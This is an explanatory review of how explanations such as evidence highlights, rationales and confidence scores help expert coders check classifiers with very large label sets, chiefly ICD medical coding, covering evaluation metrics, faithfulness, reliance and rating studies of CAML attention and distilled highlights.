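# Explanations for classifiers with very large label sets: why users want them, and whether they help experts trust and correct the model

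## Large label sets, kinds of explanation, and how help is measured

A classifier is a computer program that assigns items to categories, called labels. Many classifiers choose among a few labels, such as spam and not spam. Others have a label set (all the labels the program can choose from) of hundreds to over a hundred thousand. Diagnosis codes, customs tariff codes and species names all form label sets of this size. For these tasks, a trained person usually accepts or corrects the program's choice. Developers often add an explanation to help, for instance by marking the phrase in a patient's record that supports a diagnosis. Researchers have tested whether explanations help, but they have meant different things by "help": that a rater finds the explanation convincing, that the work goes faster, or that the person catches more of the program's mistakes.

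### Diagnosis coding as an example

When a patient leaves a US hospital, the attending doctor writes a discharge summary. A clinical coder then reads the record and assigns codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). *Aligning AI Research with the Needs of Clinical Coding Workflows* (Gan, Rybinski and colleagues, 2025) reports that these codes determine the payment group for the stay and that authorities may treat some coding errors as fraud.

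*Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* (Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2018) reports over 15,000 codes in the ninth revision, ICD-9, and over 140,000 in the two US versions of ICD-10 combined (ICD-10-CM for diagnoses and ICD-10-PCS for procedures). The ICD-10 total has since grown to about 154,000 for the October 2026 release, with 79,258 procedure codes according to *ERRATA*, a notice from the US Medicare agency, CMS, and 74,879 billable diagnosis codes according to a coding firm's tally, HCC Buddy's *FY2027 ICD-10-CM* (2026). Neighboring codes can differ by one clinical detail. For example, I50.21 means acute systolic heart failure, I50.22 chronic systolic heart failure, and I50.31 acute diastolic heart failure.

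One hospital stay usually needs several codes, so assigning them is a multi-label classification task, in which one item can correctly receive several labels. Mullenbach and colleagues worked with MIMIC-III, an open dataset of intensive-care records with 8,922 distinct ICD-9 codes and an average of 15.9 codes per discharge summary. Their model computes a separate probability for every code, so it makes 8,922 yes-or-no decisions about each document. Some newer systems use a language model that writes out the codes one after another, as in *Beyond ICD Codes* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

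Most of these codes are rare, with few or no training examples. Gan and colleagues found that the 50 most frequent codes in MIMIC-III make up only 33.92% of all code occurrences, and that no hospital stay had all its codes among those 50. Even the top 800 codes fully covered only about a fifth of stays. *Code Like Humans* (2025) cites earlier benchmarking in which a model's score on a code rose with the number of training examples up to about 100, then leveled off. The model is therefore weakest on rare codes, where human coders also have the least experience to draw on when checking its output.

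### Scoring a suggestion list

A coder cannot review thousands of probabilities, so an assisting system shows a suggestion list of the few highest-scored labels. The usual measure for such a list is precision at k, the share of the k highest-scored labels that are correct. Mullenbach and colleagues reported a precision at 8 of 0.71, or between five and six correct suggestions out of every eight. They preferred precision because the user has a fixed number of codes to review. Gan and colleagues favor recall at k, the share of all correct labels that appear in the top k, because a few wrong suggestions do little harm as long as the right ones are on the list. This argument has force in this dataset because even eight correct suggestions would omit about half the codes for an average stay, and the coder would have to find the rest unaided.

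For the full set of predictions, researchers report the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of predicted labels that are correct) with recall (the share of correct labels that the model predicted):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Micro F1 pools every decision on every label before calculating the score. Macro F1 calculates a score for each label and then averages the scores, so a label with three cases counts as much as a label with three thousand. The two methods can give very different results, even for recall alone. Suppose one label occurs 1,000 times and nine others occur 10 times each, and the model finds 900 cases of the common label and none of the others. Micro recall is 900/1,090, or 83%. Macro recall is the average of one 90% and nine zeros, or 9%.

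Real label sets behave the same way. Mullenbach and colleagues calculated that a system that predicted the 500 most common codes perfectly, and never predicted any others, would have a micro F1 of 0.842 and a macro F1 of 0.052. The gap remains in later work. On 16,155 ICD-10-CM codes, Cheng and colleagues obtained a best micro F1 of 59.5 out of 100, with a model whose macro F1 was 12.2. Older macro figures need some caution, because *Automated Medical Coding on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV* (2023) found that earlier papers had miscalculated the score and that correcting the calculation doubled it.

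### Kinds of explanation

Five kinds of explanation recur in the experiments.

An evidence highlight marks the words or regions of the input that support one predicted label. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes the common form, in which a method gives each word an importance score and the display marks the highest-scoring words. Some methods compute the scores by deleting or masking a word and measuring how much the model's output changes. Others take the scores from inside the model, as with the per-label attention of Mullenbach and colleagues, which weights the passages of a document separately for each code. Separate weights are important when the label set is large, because a highlight on "heart failure" supports I50.21, I50.22 and I50.31 equally well, and only a highlight on "acute" and "systolic" helps the coder choose among them.

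A system can instead show past cases that resemble the present one or that influenced the model during training. It can also cite a rule. For example, the CDC's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting*, the official rulebook for medical coding, requires the coder to list an underlying condition before its manifestation. A written rationale gives the reasons for a label in sentences and, unlike a highlight, can draw on knowledge that is not in the input. A confidence score is the model's estimated probability that its label is right. Some researchers do not count this as an explanation because it contains no reasons, but it can be used instead of the others to tell the user when to look harder.

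### Plausible and faithful explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to a person, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what caused the model's prediction. Researchers often conflate the two.

An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, as an invented case shows. A hospital's cardiology ward prints its name at the top of every discharge summary, and a model has learned to associate that heading with I50.21, the code for acute systolic heart failure. For one patient it predicts I50.21, and the display highlights "acute breathlessness, ejection fraction 25%". A coder would find this convincing, since a low ejection fraction is a sign of systolic failure. But the highlight is unfaithful, because deleting that phrase barely changes the model's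 score, while deleting the heading makes it collapse. This causes harm when the next patient on the ward has a faulty pacemaker and no heart failure, because the model predicts I50.21 again and the display again highlights a cardiac phrase that looks like a reason.

Conversely, an explanation could accurately describe a model's calculation, but in large numerical vectors that no coder could interpret, as Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021) point out in *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*.

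Jacovi and Goldberg argue that raters cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who could would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users do not show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions that come with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasons. Sun therefore treats usefulness to the user as a third quality, which needs its own test.

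### Trust and reliance

*Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) follows the human-factors researchers Lee and See in defining trust as the attitude that a system will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Researchers measure trust by questionnaire. Reliance is a behavior, defined by whether the person accepts a given prediction. A coder may rely on a system without trusting it, accepting its codes because the backlog leaves no time to dispute them.

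In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) define over-reliance as accepting a wrong prediction and under-reliance as rejecting a correct one. Their review found only 22 studies since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance by what people did, and 20 of those used novices, so there is little evidence on experts.

How often people agree with a model is a poor measure of how often they follow its wrong predictions or override its correct ones. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) illustrates this with a two-way choice in which the model is right 66.7% of the time and people follow it 66.7% of the time. At that same agreement rate, people are right in every case if they override the model only when it is wrong, but in 33.3% of cases if they override it only when it is right.

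Even agreement with a wrong prediction is ambiguous, because the person may have reached the same wrong answer independently (Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024, *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*). One remedy the paper describes is to ask for an unaided answer first, then show the prediction and record who switches.

### Team accuracy

The accuracy of a person working with a model has two parts:

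team accuracy = p × (share right when the model is right) + (1 − p) × (error recovery)

Here p is the model's own accuracy, and error recovery is the share of the model's wrong predictions for which the user still reaches the right answer. To recover from an error, the user must reject the wrong prediction and then find the correct label, which is much harder with 100,000 codes than with two.

Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 cases. Without explanations, coders accept 90% of its correct predictions and fix 40% of its errors, so their accuracy is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.80. With explanations, they accept 95% of the correct predictions but fix only 20% of the errors, so their accuracy is still 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.80. If coders keep the model's answer whenever they fail to fix an error, they now agree with it in 92 cases out of 100, up from 84. Judged by acceptance alone, the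 explanations would seem to help, even though accuracy is unchanged and coders fix half as many errors.

The more accurate the model, the less a fall in error recovery shows up in overall accuracy. At p = 0.8, a rise of one percentage point in agreement with correct predictions offsets a four-point fall in error recovery. At p = 0.95, it offsets a nineteen-point fall. Studies therefore need to report agreement with correct predictions and error recovery separately.

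*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports both how often people agreed with the model when it was right and how often they answered correctly when it was wrong. Participants answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, alongside model answers that were right 60% of the time. People who saw only the model's answers agreed with 62.5% of the correct ones and answered correctly on 27.5% of the questions the model got wrong, for an overall accuracy of 48.5%. For people who also saw rationales written by a language model, the rates were 89.2% and 47.5%, for an accuracy of 72.5%. Both rates were higher with rationales, so a written rationale can do more than persuade people to agree with the model, at least with 20 people per group and questions whose logic a reader can check on the page.

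The formula fits a task with one answer per item. In multi-label work, it applies to each suggested code but leaves out codes the model never suggested. An explanation attached to a suggestion doesn't directly help the coder with those missing codes.

### The same predictions, with and without explanations

To measure what an explanation adds, an experimenter has to show the same predictions to two comparable groups and the explanation to only one of them. Comparing "AI with explanation" against "no AI" cannot isolate the explanation's effect, because the predictions alone may account for any improvement.

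Well-designed studies use at least three groups. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) had one group with no AI, one with predictions only, and one with predictions and explanations. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020) also included both a no-AI and a no-explanation baseline. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues recommend a stricter baseline, the prediction together with the model's confidence score, since the score is easy to display and may help as much as an explanation. In their study of checking legal claims against contracts, neither highlights nor influential training examples improved decisions beyond that baseline.

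Studies should likewise compare minutes per case with explanations against minutes per case with predictions alone, because reading an explanation takes time and can save time only if it makes the prediction quicker to check.

An experimenter can also make the comparison within each participant by revealing the help in stages. Cohen and colleagues did this with 27 people solving visual pattern puzzles. Participants answered alone, then saw the model's answer, then saw an explanation, and could revise their answer at each stage. This design holds the prediction fixed, but people who have already answered twice may be slow to change their minds. Accuracy was 37.0% unaided, 49.8% after the prediction and 48.8% after the explanation. Comparing only the first and last stages would attribute a gain of almost 12 points to the prediction and explanation together, although all of it came from the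 prediction. Participants' confidence barely changed when they saw the prediction but rose after they read the explanation.

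## Why people who check predictions ask for the evidence

Several features of large label sets make it slow for a coder to check a suggested code. The argument for showing evidence is that, because of these features, checking a code suggested without it is likely to take nearly as long as assigning one from scratch.

### The argument

No coder knows the whole label set. *Why is medical coding so difficult?*, by Corti, a company that sells coding software, reports more than 300 US codes for diabetes mellitus alone and hundreds of new diagnosis codes a year. *Automated clinical coding* (Dong, Falis and colleagues, 2022) describes the four steps that the UK's National Health Service (NHS) teaches its coders: analyse the text, locate the code, assign it and verify it. Coders look codes up, so they often can't tell from memory whether an unfamiliar suggestion is right or whether a neighbouring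 code would be better.

Neighboring codes, like the heart failure codes above, differ in small details, and even trained people make mistakes with them. Dong and colleagues cite a Scottish audit for 2019–2020 in which coders got the main condition right 92.5% of the time at three digits and 88.8% at four.

The model helps least with rare codes. According to the same review, as of 2022 the best systems placed at most about 40% of the codes with fewer than five training examples among their top 10 or 15 suggestions.

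The record is also long, and the evidence for a code may be a single phrase. Discharge summaries in MIMIC-III average about 1,500 words and can exceed 10,000, and a coder should also read the radiology and pathology reports. According to Corti, the full documentation of an average intensive-care stay at the Boston hospital where the dataset was collected is more than 10,000 words long. In one summary that Mullenbach and colleagues quote, the evidence for code 442.84, "aneurysm of other visceral artery", is a short phrase mentioning a "right hepatic artery branch pseudoaneurysm". A coder who searched the text for "visceral" would miss it.

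Finally, the coder has to answer for the result. In Australia, IHACPA's *Standards for Ethical Conduct in Clinical Coding* (2022) tell coders to ensure that the clinical record justifies the codes they select. In Taiwan, coding errors can cost a hospital money, according to *Application of Clinical Department–Specific AI-Assisted Coding Using Taiwan Diagnosis-Related Groups*. In the US, GAO's *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a briefing from Congress's audit office, warns that inaccuracies may harm patients or lead insurers to pay too much or too little. An auditor who questions a code will want to see the sentence in the record that supports it, not just the model's score.

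Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue more generally that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Their example is a program that tells someone a maze has a way out. If the program only answers "yes", the person must either believe it or solve the maze. If it also draws the path, the person can trace it in seconds. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Coding is often similar, since finding the right phrase among 10,000 words is slow but reading it is quick.

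Some suggested codes are quick to check even without evidence. The coder doesn't have to locate and assign the code, and can tell from its description what to look for. If the record contains the words "acute systolic heart failure", a text search finds them at once. Checking is more likely to take nearly as long as coding without a suggestion when the doctor paraphrased the condition, or when the grounds lie in several documents and the coder has to connect them. In those cases the missing evidence can also cause under-reliance because, as Corti points out, a coder who fails to find the grounds may dismiss a correct code.

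### What coding professionals ask for

Dong and colleagues concluded from two and a half years of project work, and from discussions with coding experts in Scotland and the rest of the UK, that coders "need to understand how the decisions are made by the system". They wrote that researchers still had to evaluate whether highlights were useful to coders. They also listed an open question about how to present suggestions so that coders could easily ignore the wrong ones.

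The US Medicare agency put a similar question to the public in February 2026. In CMS's *Request for Information (RFI) Related to Comprehensive Regulations to Uncover Suspicious Healthcare* (2026), a document mostly about fraud, the agency asked how software should display AI-generated code recommendations to human reviewers. The American Health Information Management Association, which has over 61,000 members, answered in a letter that March. According to AHIMA (2026), professionals want a tool to show:

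- the pathway by which it identified the code
- where in the record the supporting documentation is
- a confidence score, so that reviewers can decide which codes to look at first
- an audit process with reports on how the tool makes decisions

They also want the tool to identify which coding decisions a person made and which the AI made. The letter gives no counts, so it is evidence of what the profession's US body wants, but not of how many coders share each wish. AHIMA also holds that no AI tool should make coding determinations on its own, and most of the items on the list would help a human reviewer stay in charge.

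The demand also exists outside the United States. The *AI Position Paper* (2025) from IFHIMA, the international federation of health-information associations, supports "explainability dashboards" for finding data-related risks. In *The Anatomy of Evidence* (2025), Beckh, Studeny and colleagues include both regulators and coders among those to whom transparency matters. Coders who tried *MKE-Coder* (2025), a system for Chinese medical records, said that seeing evidence made them trust and accept its suggestions more. The researchers also defined a grade of "fully supported" evidence, which is strong enough that a coder can skip reviewing the rest of the record.

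Clinicians, who use AI for other tasks, are less united on whether they need explanations. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a study of acute care, 79% of survey respondents agreed that understanding how AI produces its outputs increases trust, while 47% agreed that AI systems are reliable and accurate. But the 23 NHS clinicians interviewed about heart tracings for *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation* valued explainability but did not consider it essential if the system was accurate.

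All this evidence is about what people want and say they trust, and it doesn't show whether highlights make their codes more accurate.

### A worked example with 2018 figures

Rough figures for the 2018 model of Mullenbach and colleagues, now historical, show where a coder's time goes. The average discharge summary had 1,485 words and 15.9 correct codes. The model's precision at 8 was 0.71, so its top eight suggestions gave a coder about 5.7 right codes and 2.3 wrong ones, and left out about ten correct codes.

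The time estimate needs three assumptions, none of them measured:

- The coder reads 250 words a minute, so one reading of the summary takes 5.9 minutes.
- Judging whether a passage justifies a code takes 15 seconds.
- A highlight, with enough surrounding text to make sense of it, is 50 words long and takes 12 seconds to read.

Without highlights, the coder reads the summary once with all eight suggestions in mind, then judges each. With highlights, the coder reads and judges only the marked passages. For k suggestions:

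time without highlights = reading time + k × judging time

time with highlights = k × (highlight time + judging time)

This gives 7.9 minutes for eight suggestions without highlights and 3.6 minutes with them. The time without highlights is close to the 7–8 minutes that an NHS Scotland coder spends on a whole case, according to Dong and colleagues. The comparison is rough because Scottish cases differ from American intensive-care stays, but it fits the claim that checking unexplained codes takes about as long as coding from scratch.

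Highlights save more time on longer records. Reading a 10,000-word record once takes 40 minutes, while reading eight highlights still takes under two. Coders skim, so the actual difference is smaller, but highlights should still be faster.

The 3.6 minutes is a best case, because highlights are more useful for confirming a code than for ruling it out. A coder can accept a code once the highlighted phrase justifies it, but if the phrase falls short, the code may still be right because the evidence may be elsewhere in the summary. Fok and Weld note the same asymmetry in their maze example, where a drawn path that runs through a wall does not prove that no other path exists. To be certain about the 2.3 wrong suggestions, a coder has to read beyond the highlights, since rejecting codes on the highlight alone will sometimes discard a correct one.

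Some of the 2.3 codes counted as wrong may be correct. Hospital coders assigned the dataset's codes, and Dong and colleagues cite work suggesting that these coders left out many codes that applied. A good highlight would help a second coder notice such omissions.

### Codes the model never suggested

The ten codes missing from the list have no highlights, because the model never suggested them. A coder who uses the highlights perfectly accepts all 5.7 correct suggestions and rejects all the wrong ones. If the coder stops there, every code on the final list is right, but the list contains 36% of the codes it should. To find the others, the coder must read the summary, which takes 5.9 minutes, so checking takes about 7.9 minutes with or without highlights. In this example, highlights save time only by letting the coder skip the reading that finds missing codes.

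A longer list helps somewhat. When the 2018 model suggested 15 codes, about 8.4 of them (56%) were correct. The seven extra suggestions add 2.7 correct codes and 4.3 wrong ones. With highlights, the coder could check those seven in a little over three minutes, or about 70 seconds for each correct code gained. So highlights can indirectly reduce the number of missing codes by making a longer list quick enough to check, though 7.5 codes are still missing with the longer list.

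Unmarked text might also be a clue. If a paragraph about kidney failure has no highlight, an alert coder may wonder why, but only if they read that paragraph.

### What newer systems change

Newer systems miss fewer codes, though it is hard to establish how many fewer. A University of Glasgow summary of CliniCoCo, a system tested on records from two Chinese hospitals, gives F1 scores of around 0.80–0.84. GAO cites one developer's figure of more than 95% accuracy at a health system with five hospitals, but adds that few independent studies have evaluated such tools. Some AHIMA members report 70% alignment with human coders. These figures can't be used to rank the systems because they come from different code sets and definitions of accuracy.

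They can still show how the coder's task changes. The table applies each level to the same average summary, with 15.9 correct codes. For the newer levels, it assumes that the system suggests 15.9 codes and that precision and recall both equal the stated figure. The last column divides the 5.9 minutes that one full reading takes by the number of missing codes.

| System | Right suggestions | Wrong suggestions | Missing codes | Minutes of reading per missing code |
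|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 model, 8 suggestions | 5.7 | 2.3 | 10.2 | 0.6 |
| 2018 model, 15 suggestions | 8.4 | 6.6 | 7.5 | 0.8 |
| 70% | 11.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| 82% | 13.0 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| 95% | 15.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 7.5 |

At 95%, highlights cover nearly everything that belongs on the final list, so the missing-code limit matters much less for the average case. A full reading also becomes hard to justify to a manager, since it takes seven and a half minutes to recover one code. Coders will probably stop doing it, and the codes that remain missing are likely to be the rare ones. Coders may also miss more of the wrong suggestions, because they have less reason to look closely at each highlight when they find an error in one code out of twenty than when they find one in every four.

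GAO describes some new tools that can also assign codes without a coder. If hospitals use them that way, the auditor who later examines the claim needs the evidence instead, and the auditor did not read the record when it was coded.

### Is proven accuracy enough?

Some writers on medical AI think the demand for explanations is misplaced. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022), which defends interpretability, describes these critics' view that explainable systems are likely to be less accurate and that preferring them may be a "lethal prejudice". The critics note that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because experience showed that it did. On their view, a hospital should test AI systems as it would test drugs and use the one that performs best, whether or not it explains its predictions.

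Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that testing a system doesn't rule out explaining it. They also dispute the comparison with drugs. Hospitals let only specialists operate radiography machines, because the operator has to understand how the machine can fail. AI systems can fail in ways that a past trial would not reveal, such as when the incoming data changes.

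The objection is also weaker in medical coding, because a highlight added after the prediction doesn't change the prediction and so doesn't reduce accuracy. The trade-off between accuracy and explanation arises when a hospital picks a simpler model so that people can follow it.

It is also hard to prove that a system is accurate on each label. A tester who sees no errors in 59 cases of a code can be 95% confident that the error rate for that code is below 5%. Dong and colleagues report that around 5,000 codes appear fewer than ten times in the MIMIC-III training data. A trial can show that a system is accurate on average but provide almost no evidence of its accuracy on a particular rare code.

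Unlike the doctor who prescribes aspirin, the coder needs to know whether a particular record justifies a particular code, and the answer is in the record. The accuracy-first view is stronger for predictions that can't be checked against the input, such as which patients will fall ill next year. No highlighted phrase could show whether such a prediction is right, so the model's track record is the best evidence available.

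### False reassurance about single cases

A second objection is that the explanations current methods produce can be useful for studying a model's general behavior but not for judging one prediction. Ghassemi and colleagues argued this in 2021, as Cinà and colleagues report. A user looking at a single explanation often can't tell whether it makes sense, and relies on intuition instead.

Medical images are the clearest case. If a heatmap highlights the kidney in a scan, the doctor assumes that the model recognized a kidney, but it may have responded to something else in the same pixels. Based on a study of such heatmaps, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School calls them "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions" in Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*.

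Cinà and colleagues accept the danger for images but think it is much smaller for health records, where each item has a plain meaning. If an explanation highlights a patient's glucose level, a clinician can judge whether glucose is relevant. The same is true of text, since the words "acute systolic heart failure" in a doctor's assessment support the code I50.21 however the model used them. Fok and Weld go further and call faithfulness "largely irrelevant" to the decision on a single case, because the user needs to know whether the answer is right, and knowing how the model reached it doesn't settle that.

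This reply works for the coder checking one code, but not for someone who wants to know whether the model is sound. In the earlier cardiology ward example, the coder would have been right to accept the first patient's code, but nobody would have learned that the model relied on the page heading.

Even for one code, a highlight can mislead by what it leaves out. "Pneumonia" looks like good evidence on its own, even if the words before it are "no sign of". Documents in one record can also contradict each other, as Dong and colleagues note, so a highlighted sentence from the admission note may be out of date by discharge. The estimate above allowed 50 words per highlight because coders need context. Showing only the marked phrase would be faster to check but more likely to mislead them.

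### Persuasion without information

An explanation can also make people more confident without giving them any way to check the prediction. Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026) warn in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* that an explanation may be persuasive "yet provide little evidence that the prediction is dependable". According to Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*, the legal scholar Boris Babic and colleagues call the false impression of insight that after-the-fact explanations create "ersatz understanding". *To explain or not to explain?*, a review of the debate, cites experimental evidence that explanations may even make wrong predictions harder to recognize.

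The argument that explanations make predictions less work to check applies only to explanations that lead to checkable evidence. A highlight directs the coder to words that a doctor wrote. A written rationale can be worded just as confidently when the code is wrong as when it is right. "The patient's presentation is consistent with acute systolic heart failure" gives a coder nothing to check, whereas a coder can look up "The echocardiogram report of March 3 gives an ejection fraction of 25%" and catch it if it is false.

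### Predictions that experiments can test

If the argument is right, then compared with the same suggestions shown without explanations:

1. Highlights should reduce the time per suggestion, and the saving should be larger for long records than for short ones.
2. Coders should reject more of the wrong suggestions without rejecting more of the right ones. If acceptance rises for right and wrong suggestions alike, the highlights are persuading people.
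3. Coders should find no more of the codes that the model never suggested. They may find fewer, if they read the highlights and skip the record.
4. The benefit should be greatest where the highlight marks the detail that separates neighboring codes, such as "acute" or "systolic", and small where it marks only "heart failure".
5. Explanations that the user can check against the input or a rule should reduce over-reliance more than importance scores or general reasoning do. Deliberately irrelevant highlights should make people more suspicious of a suggestion, and if people accept it just as often, they are not using the evidence to check.

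## Highlighted phrases in medical coding: how they are produced and how coders rate them

Much of the later work on highlights in medical coding builds on CAML (Convolutional Attention for Multi-Label classification), a 2018 model by Mullenbach and colleagues. Newer models predict codes more accurately, but many still choose a phrase for each code in a similar way, and CAML's method is simple enough to follow step by step.

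### How CAML chooses a phrase

CAML turns each word of a discharge summary into a list of numbers, called a vector, and then combines neighboring words. Each position n in the text ends up with a vector hₙ that describes a short run of words. These position vectors are the same for every code, but the model also learns a separate vector u for each of the 8,922 codes. To score a position for a code, it multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products, written u · hₙ. It then converts the scores into attention weights, which are all positive and add up to one:

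αₙ = exp(u · hₙ) / Σₘ exp(u · hₘ)

The sum in the denominator runs over every position m in the text. If a text had only three positions, with scores of 4, 2 and 1 for some code, their weights would be 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Because the weights always add up to one, some position gets the highest weight even if nothing in the text supports the code.

The model next averages the position vectors using these weights and computes the code's probability from the average:

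v = Σₙ αₙ hₙ

probability = σ(β · v + b)

The model also learns a vector β and a number b for each code, and the function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. A similar network without attention would make one summary of the document and use it for all 8,922 codes.

The highlight is the four-word phrase with the largest weight, shown with five words of context on each side. Mullenbach and colleagues chose four words as roughly the length a human reader would pick out.

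This method found the right phrase in the earlier aneurysm example. It did worse on code 428.20, "systolic heart failure, unspecified", where it chose a passage about a leaking heart valve. A simpler model found much better evidence in the same note, a mention of "systolic dysfunction" on a recent heart scan. Even that snippet lacked its most useful detail, the ejection fraction, because the researchers had removed standalone numbers from the text, leaving "ef of seen on recent echo".

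### One physician's ratings

To test the phrases, Mullenbach and colleagues showed a physician 100 randomly chosen predicted codes, each with four snippets from four unnamed methods. The physician selected every snippet that adequately explained the code and could mark some as highly informative.

The three rival methods were a convolutional network without attention, logistic regression, and text matching. Logistic regression gives each word a fixed weight for each code. Text matching picks the phrase whose words best match the code's official description, giving more weight to rare words.

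| Method | Informative | Highly informative |
|---|---|---|
| CAML | 46 | 22 |
| Text similarity | 48 | 20 |
| Logistic regression | 41 | 18 |
| Network without attention | 36 | 13 |

The first column appears to include the second, because Wood-Doughty and colleagues, who later worked with the same ratings, reported that 42% of the snippets across all methods were informative. If so, the physician rejected more than half of CAML's highlights.

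Text similarity did about as well as CAML, since a difference of two in 100 is well within chance. But the comparison favored text similarity, because the researchers left out the cases where it had nothing to highlight. In these cases, about 12% of the total, no phrase in the note shared a word with the code's description. Coders most need a highlight in such notes, because the doctor described the condition in different words. Beckh and colleagues also found that wording often differs. When they compared code descriptions with evidence that professional coders had marked, most descriptions shared almost no words with the evidence, although a few, such as the one for snoring, matched closely.

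The ranking is also fragile. The stored ratings no longer included the method behind each snippet, so Wood-Doughty and colleagues had to retrain the models and infer which method had probably produced each one. In their reconstruction, CAML scored 54, text similarity 48, the network without attention 46 and logistic regression 43. This puts CAML ahead of text similarity and moves the network without attention from last place to third.

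### Professional coders and lay annotators

In *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2022) ran a much larger test, with raters who included professional medical coders. They compared two ways of explaining a newer coding model named RAC (Read, Attend, and Code). One used attention weights, much as CAML does. The other used distillation, in which a simple model is trained to imitate a complex one. The researchers trained a linear model for each code to imitate RAC's output and highlighted the words it weighted most heavily. Both methods showed four words with five more on each side.

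The researchers took 3,813 predictions on which RAC and its linear imitation agreed, so each prediction came with two snippets, one from each method. Two lay annotators with no coding experience worked on them full time for two weeks, and six certified coders worked part time for three weeks. Both groups followed the same instructions and did not know which method had produced each snippet.

| Snippets | Raters | Highly informative | Informative | Irrelevant | At least informative |
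|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Lay annotators | 1,652 | 1,389 | 772 | 79.8% |
| Attention | Coders | 1,283 | 1,094 | 1,436 | 62.3% |
| Distilled model | Lay annotators | 865 | 1,318 | 1,630 | 57.3% |
| Distilled model | Coders | 145 | 212 | 3,456 | 9.4% |

Kim and colleagues attribute the gap to the lay annotators' limited medical knowledge. One of their sample questions, for code 521.00, "dental caries, unspecified", suggests how this might work. Both snippets mention dental extractions, but only in the words around the four-word phrases, which are about a heart catheterization and abdominal surgery. A lay reader may see "dental" in both the code and the snippet and accept the match. A coder knows that dentists pull teeth for several reasons, so an extraction does not document decay.

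The two groups also disagreed about which snippets were good. Kim and colleagues measured their agreement with Jaccard similarity, the number of snippets that both groups gave a certain grade divided by the number that at least one group gave it. For attention snippets graded highly informative, the similarity was 39.2%, which implies that coders gave the top grade to about 830, or only half, of the 1,652 snippets that lay annotators gave it to. For distilled snippets, the similarity was 7.0%, which implies that coders gave the top grade to about 66 of the lay annotators' 865.

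Lay raters are therefore a poor substitute for coders. No fixed correction would make up the difference, because they were 17 percentage points more generous than coders on attention snippets and 48 points more on distilled ones. A study that used only lay raters would have concluded that the distilled model's highlights support the code more than half the time, when coders put it at less than one in ten. Both groups preferred attention, so lay ratings may be good enough to choose between two very different methods, but they can't show whether the better one is good enough to use.

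Even the coders' 62% may be too high. The test set has 3,373 discharge summaries with about 16 codes each, so the 3,813 predictions cover only a small part of it. These are predictions on which a strong model and a much weaker one agree, so the codes are probably among the easier ones.

### Whether attention shows the model's reasons

The ratings measure plausibility. Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights are also faithful to the model's reasoning. As Wood-Doughty and colleagues recount, Jain and Wallace showed that attention can misrepresent that reasoning. Wiegreffe, one of CAML's authors, and Pinter replied that these explanations are often plausible, though not always faithful.

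CAML's own formulas show how a highlight can mislead. Substituting the weighted average into the last formula gives:

β · v + b = Σₙ αₙ (β · hₙ) + b

Each position's contribution to the prediction is its attention weight multiplied by β · hₙ, but the highlight depends only on the weight. In the earlier invented example, a model predicted I50.21 because of a cardiology ward's heading. Suppose the phrase about breathlessness has a weight of 0.6 and a β · hₙ of 0.1, so it contributes 0.06. The heading has a weight of 0.3 and a β · hₙ of 5, so it contributes 1.5. The rest of the text has a weight of 0.1 and contributes nothing. The display highlights the phrase about breathlessness, although the heading contributes 25 times as much. If someone deleted that phrase, the remaining weights would be rescaled to sum to 1. The heading's weight would rise to 0.75 and its contribution to 3.75, making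 the model more confident in the code.

Wood-Doughty and colleagues proposed distillation to avoid this problem. They trained 8,922 linear models, one per code, to reproduce the probabilities predicted by DR-CAML, a version of CAML that also learns from the codes' descriptions. A linear model adds up a fixed weight for each word in the note, so readers can see which words produced its score.

These linear models were trained on DR-CAML's output instead of the correct codes. On new notes, their scores had a correlation of 0.79 with DR-CAML's, compared with −0.20 for linear models trained on the correct codes. The models trained on DR-CAML's output were worse at reproducing its yes-or-no decisions, with a micro F1 of 0.42. The researchers think this is mainly because the linear models' scores are not true probabilities, which makes a fixed cutoff unreliable.

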